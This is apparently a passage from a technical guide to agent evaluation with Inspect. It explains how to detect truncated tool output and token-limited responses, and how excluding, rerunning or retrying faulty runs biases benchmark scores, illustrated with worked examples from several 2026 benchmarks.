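Counting takes almost no effort, so it comes before reading the transcripts. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn logs into tables with one row per run, message or event. An evaluator can use these tables to plot the lengths of tool results, the number of messages per run and the time each run took. A cluster at one value suggests a limit or a loop, as with B4's apologies.

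Inspect doesn't count runs that hit a limit as errors, so they are easy to overlook. It scores them like any other run, and UK AISI's *Setting Limits* says the result is nearly always "incorrect". The exceptions can still matter, as Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the graded timeouts on Terminal-Bench had passed.

The same tables can list the very short passes and the tasks that every model fails, so that a person can read those first.

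The following pseudocode uses the fields in Inspect's log to check for truncation. It also flags when a model's response was cut off, which is a different fault.

```
for sample in log.samples:
    for event in sample.events:

        if event.event == "model":
            if event.output.stop_reason == "max_tokens":
                flag(sample, "model response cut")

        if event.event == "tool":
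            text = text of the message with id event.message_id
            add length of text to lengths[event.function]

            if event.truncated:
                before, after = event.truncated
                flag(sample, "tool output cut", before, after)
            else if text contains a known truncation marker:
                flag(sample, "possible cut by a tool")
            else if this tool returns JSON and text does not parse:
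                flag(sample, "damaged JSON")
            else if text is empty and there is no event.error:
                flag(sample, "empty output")

for function in lengths:
    if many lengths are at or just below the maximum:
        flag(function, "possible unrecorded limit")
```

The check will raise some false alarms, because a file that the agent reads may contain the word "truncated" and many commands print nothing when they work correctly. It will also miss output truncated by an off-the-shelf agent such as Claude Code, which runs inside the container with its own tools. Inspect does not carry out those tool calls, so an evaluator has to search for truncation markers in the messages sent to the model.

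Comparing the pass rates of flagged and unflagged runs of the same task can suggest whether the lost output mattered. Hard tasks often produce long output, so in a comparison across tasks, flagged runs would probably fail more often even if truncation did no harm.

Scanners run next, starting with text searches and then language models. Both make mistakes, so a person then reads the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the others.

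### Affected runs and the score

Suppose 100 runs produce 55 passes, 35 failures and 10 results that are unreliable because of a fault. If the evaluator counts the 10 as failures, the score is 55%. If the evaluator excludes them, the score is 55 of 90, or 61%. If the evaluator treats them as unknown, the score lies between 55% (all 10 would have failed) and 65% (all 10 would have passed).

The 61% is correct only if the affected runs would have passed as often as the others. That is plausible when an account runs out of credit at a random moment, but much less so when a container runs out of memory on the largest tasks. The range doesn't depend on this assumption, but it gets wider as more runs are affected. Buchanan and colleagues left infrastructure failures, about 27% of all trials, out of their analysis of how Terminal-Bench runs ended. With that many results unknown, a 50% pass rate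 among the remaining runs would mean an overall rate between 37% and 64%.

Software settings can make this choice without the evaluator noticing. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs: one correct, one incorrect, one that ends in a scoring error and one that gets an unreadable verdict from the grading model. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, based on the first two. If the other two results are treated as unknown, accuracy across all four runs is between 25% and 75%. If the third run had instead failed while the agent was working, and the evaluator had set Inspect to score unfinished work, the reported accuracy could have been about 33%.

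Inspect reports how many samples it scored and how many it could not, but these counts can miss unscored attempts when a task is run more than once. If an agent attempts a task twice, with one correct result and one unreadable verdict, Inspect by default averages the results it has. It then counts the task as fully correct and reports zero unscored samples.

An evaluation can also exclude refusals from its score. By default, Inspect scores a refused run on whatever the agent produced, but a setting described in UK AISI's *Handling Errors* turns refusals into errors, which normally receive no score. Excluding refusals can turn a very low score into a perfect one, as it would have for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench.

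Whether to count or replace a failed run should depend on what caused the failure. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer infrastructure, retries runs that fail before the agent starts. After that, it grades everything, including any damage the agent does to its own environment, so that agents don't get a second attempt after a crash. If the damage stops the grader from running, the attempt scores zero.

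This rule is clear, but it also counts against the agent any fault in the test environment that appears after the start. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which has agents make programs faster, instead decides by the type of failure. It scores timeouts and runs that exhaust their memory as the agent's failures, and replaces runs interrupted by the model provider or the infrastructure.

An exclusion rule can be unfair if it depends on the grade. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) audited 1,910 exchanges with a simulated user and found that 11% of the user's decisions were wrong. It excludes a run only if a wrong decision could have changed a criterion that the run failed. Wrong decisions can also help an agent pass, but the rule doesn't exclude those runs.

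The size of the resulting bias depends on how many faults there are and how often they change a run's outcome. In an extreme case, 50 of 100 runs pass and a harmless fault occurs in 10 passes and 10 failures. Excluding only the 10 affected failures raises the pass rate to 50 of 90, or 56%, although the original 50% was correct.

A comparison between models should also exclude the same tasks for every model. When *OptiArena* (2026) has to exclude a whole game because of an infrastructure defect, it excludes that game for every model and reports the exclusion. If it dropped a hard game for only one model, that model would face an easier test.

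### Rerunning without inflating the score

Rerunning is usually better than excluding, provided that the evaluator has fixed the cause. A rerun with the same fault can fail in the same way, as the kernel-trace agent's did. Rerunning only the affected failures inflates the score, even if the affected passes seem fine.

Suppose that every run has a 50% chance of passing and that a check flags 20 of 100 runs regardless of their result. On average, 10 of the flagged runs have passed and 10 have failed. If the evaluator reruns the 10 failures, 5 of them will pass on average. The expected score is then 55%, although the true rate is 50%. With p as the true pass rate and f as the share of flagged runs:

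expected score = p + f × p(1 − p)

Rerunning all 20 flagged runs gives an expected score of 50%, because about as many passes turn into failures as failures into passes. Rerunning only the failures until they pass would raise the score to 60%.

Rerunning only the failures still inflates the score when the fault is real. Suppose the fault spoils half of the flagged runs that would have passed, leaving 5 passes and 15 failures among the 20. The reported score is then 45%. Rerunning the 15 failures with a repaired harness raises it to 52.5% on average, while rerunning all 20 gives the correct 50% on average. The extra 2.5 points come from chance, because agents seldom get the same result every time they attempt a task. If they did, rerunning only the failures would be harmless.

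Inspect lets an evaluator mark any run as invalid, with a reason, and retries the marked runs when the evaluator next runs that set of evaluations (UK AISI). The evaluator should mark every flagged run, including those that passed.

Automatic retries cause a similar problem. UK AISI warns that inputs that trigger an error in the agent get more attempts, so they may have a higher chance of success. It advises comparing the results of retried runs with the rest. The tasks that cause errors may be easier or harder than average, so a difference doesn't prove bias. Inspect keeps the error from each earlier attempt, but only the events since the last call to the model, so a reader can't reconstruct the whole attempt.

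Retries can bias a score even if nobody looks at the grades. The AI company DeepSeek warns that restarting interrupted responses from scratch favours short ones, since they are more likely to finish before the next interruption (quoted in Grabowski, *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*).

The same can happen to agent runs. Suppose an agent takes a quick approach in half of its attempts, passing 40% of them, and a slow approach in the other half, passing 70%. Its true pass rate is 55%. If an unreliable server interrupts 10% of the quick attempts and 50% of the slow ones, and the harness restarts each interrupted attempt until one finishes, about 64% of the finished attempts will be quick and the measured pass rate will fall to 51%.

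Continuing an interrupted run from a saved state avoids this bias. *Accelerate Bench* does this for some of its replacement runs. Since late October 2026, Inspect's retries have also resumed from the latest saved checkpoint (UK AISI).

Setting the rules in advance prevents most of the other problems. *Async-RBench* (2026) reruns an attempt only after a documented infrastructure fault, never because of a low score, and uses exactly one valid result for each planned run. *ThunderSync* (2026) records every retry. If a task remains unavailable, it reports the evaluation as incomplete rather than dropping the task. *CheckerBench* (2026) allows two more attempts after an infrastructure failure, then lists any unresolved case separately from the agent's failures.

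Readers also need to know how many runs the evaluator replaced. For eight of its agents, *Accelerate Bench* lists 768 scored runs and 414 unscored ones. Most of the unscored runs had failed at the model provider (215) or been cancelled with the infrastructure (108). Another 65 were valid but surplus, because the benchmark kept only the three most recent valid runs of each task. Selecting runs by date prevented anyone from picking the three with the best scores.

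### Bounds for cut model responses

A limit can also cut off what the model writes, which is a different fault from truncated tool output. If a response reaches its token limit in the middle of a tool call, the call may never run.

*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this fault affected one of its results. It tested 21 combinations of model and settings on the same office tasks with either 8 or 128 tools. The success rate was 12.3 percentage points lower with 128 tools, which looks like evidence that models struggle to choose among many tools.

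The harness limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and with some providers this included the model's hidden reasoning. When a response reached the limit, the run ended and was counted as a failure. The limit cut off 411 of the 3,024 runs with 128 tools (13.6%) and 48 of the 3,024 with 8 tools (1.6%). In 391 of the 411, the model had not yet called a tool.

Xu and colleagues left the results of the cut-off runs unknown and calculated the two extremes:

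- If all the cut-off runs with 128 tools would have succeeded, and none of those with 8 tools, the effect of the longer menu is −12.3 + 13.6 = +1.3 points.
- If the reverse is true, the effect is −12.3 − 1.6 = −13.9 points.

The longer menu could therefore have done anywhere from no harm to serious harm. These bounds assume that the other runs would have ended the same way under a higher limit.

To narrow the range, the researchers reran the six combinations with the most cut-off responses, using both the original token limit and one 16 times as high. The higher limit cut off at most 1.4% of their runs with 128 tools, and the effect of the longer menu shrank from −43.7 to −2.7 points. For these six, the original limit caused most of the apparent difficulty. Token limits don't explain every loss, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points with the longer menu although the limit cut off only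 0.7% of its runs.

In a separate experiment, the researchers raised the limit only fourfold for two combinations with many cut-off responses. The limit still cut off 20% to 25% of these combinations' runs with 128 tools, and the effect of the menu hardly changed, from −23.6 to −21.3 points. An evaluator who had not counted the cut-off responses again could have wrongly concluded that the limit was harmless.

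The problem was not visible in the successful runs. Their median response was 152 tokens long and 99% of their responses were under 500, so the token limit looked generous. The failure labels were also misleading. The grader labeled 849 runs as failures to select the right tool, but none of them had called any tool, and 838 had ended because they hit the token limit.

The same kind of bound works for truncated tool output if the harness records which runs it affected, but the range may be too wide to be useful. Kumar found truncation markers in 61% of coding runs, so treating all of those results as unknown would give a range 61 percentage points wide. Rerunning the same tasks with a higher output limit would be far more informative.
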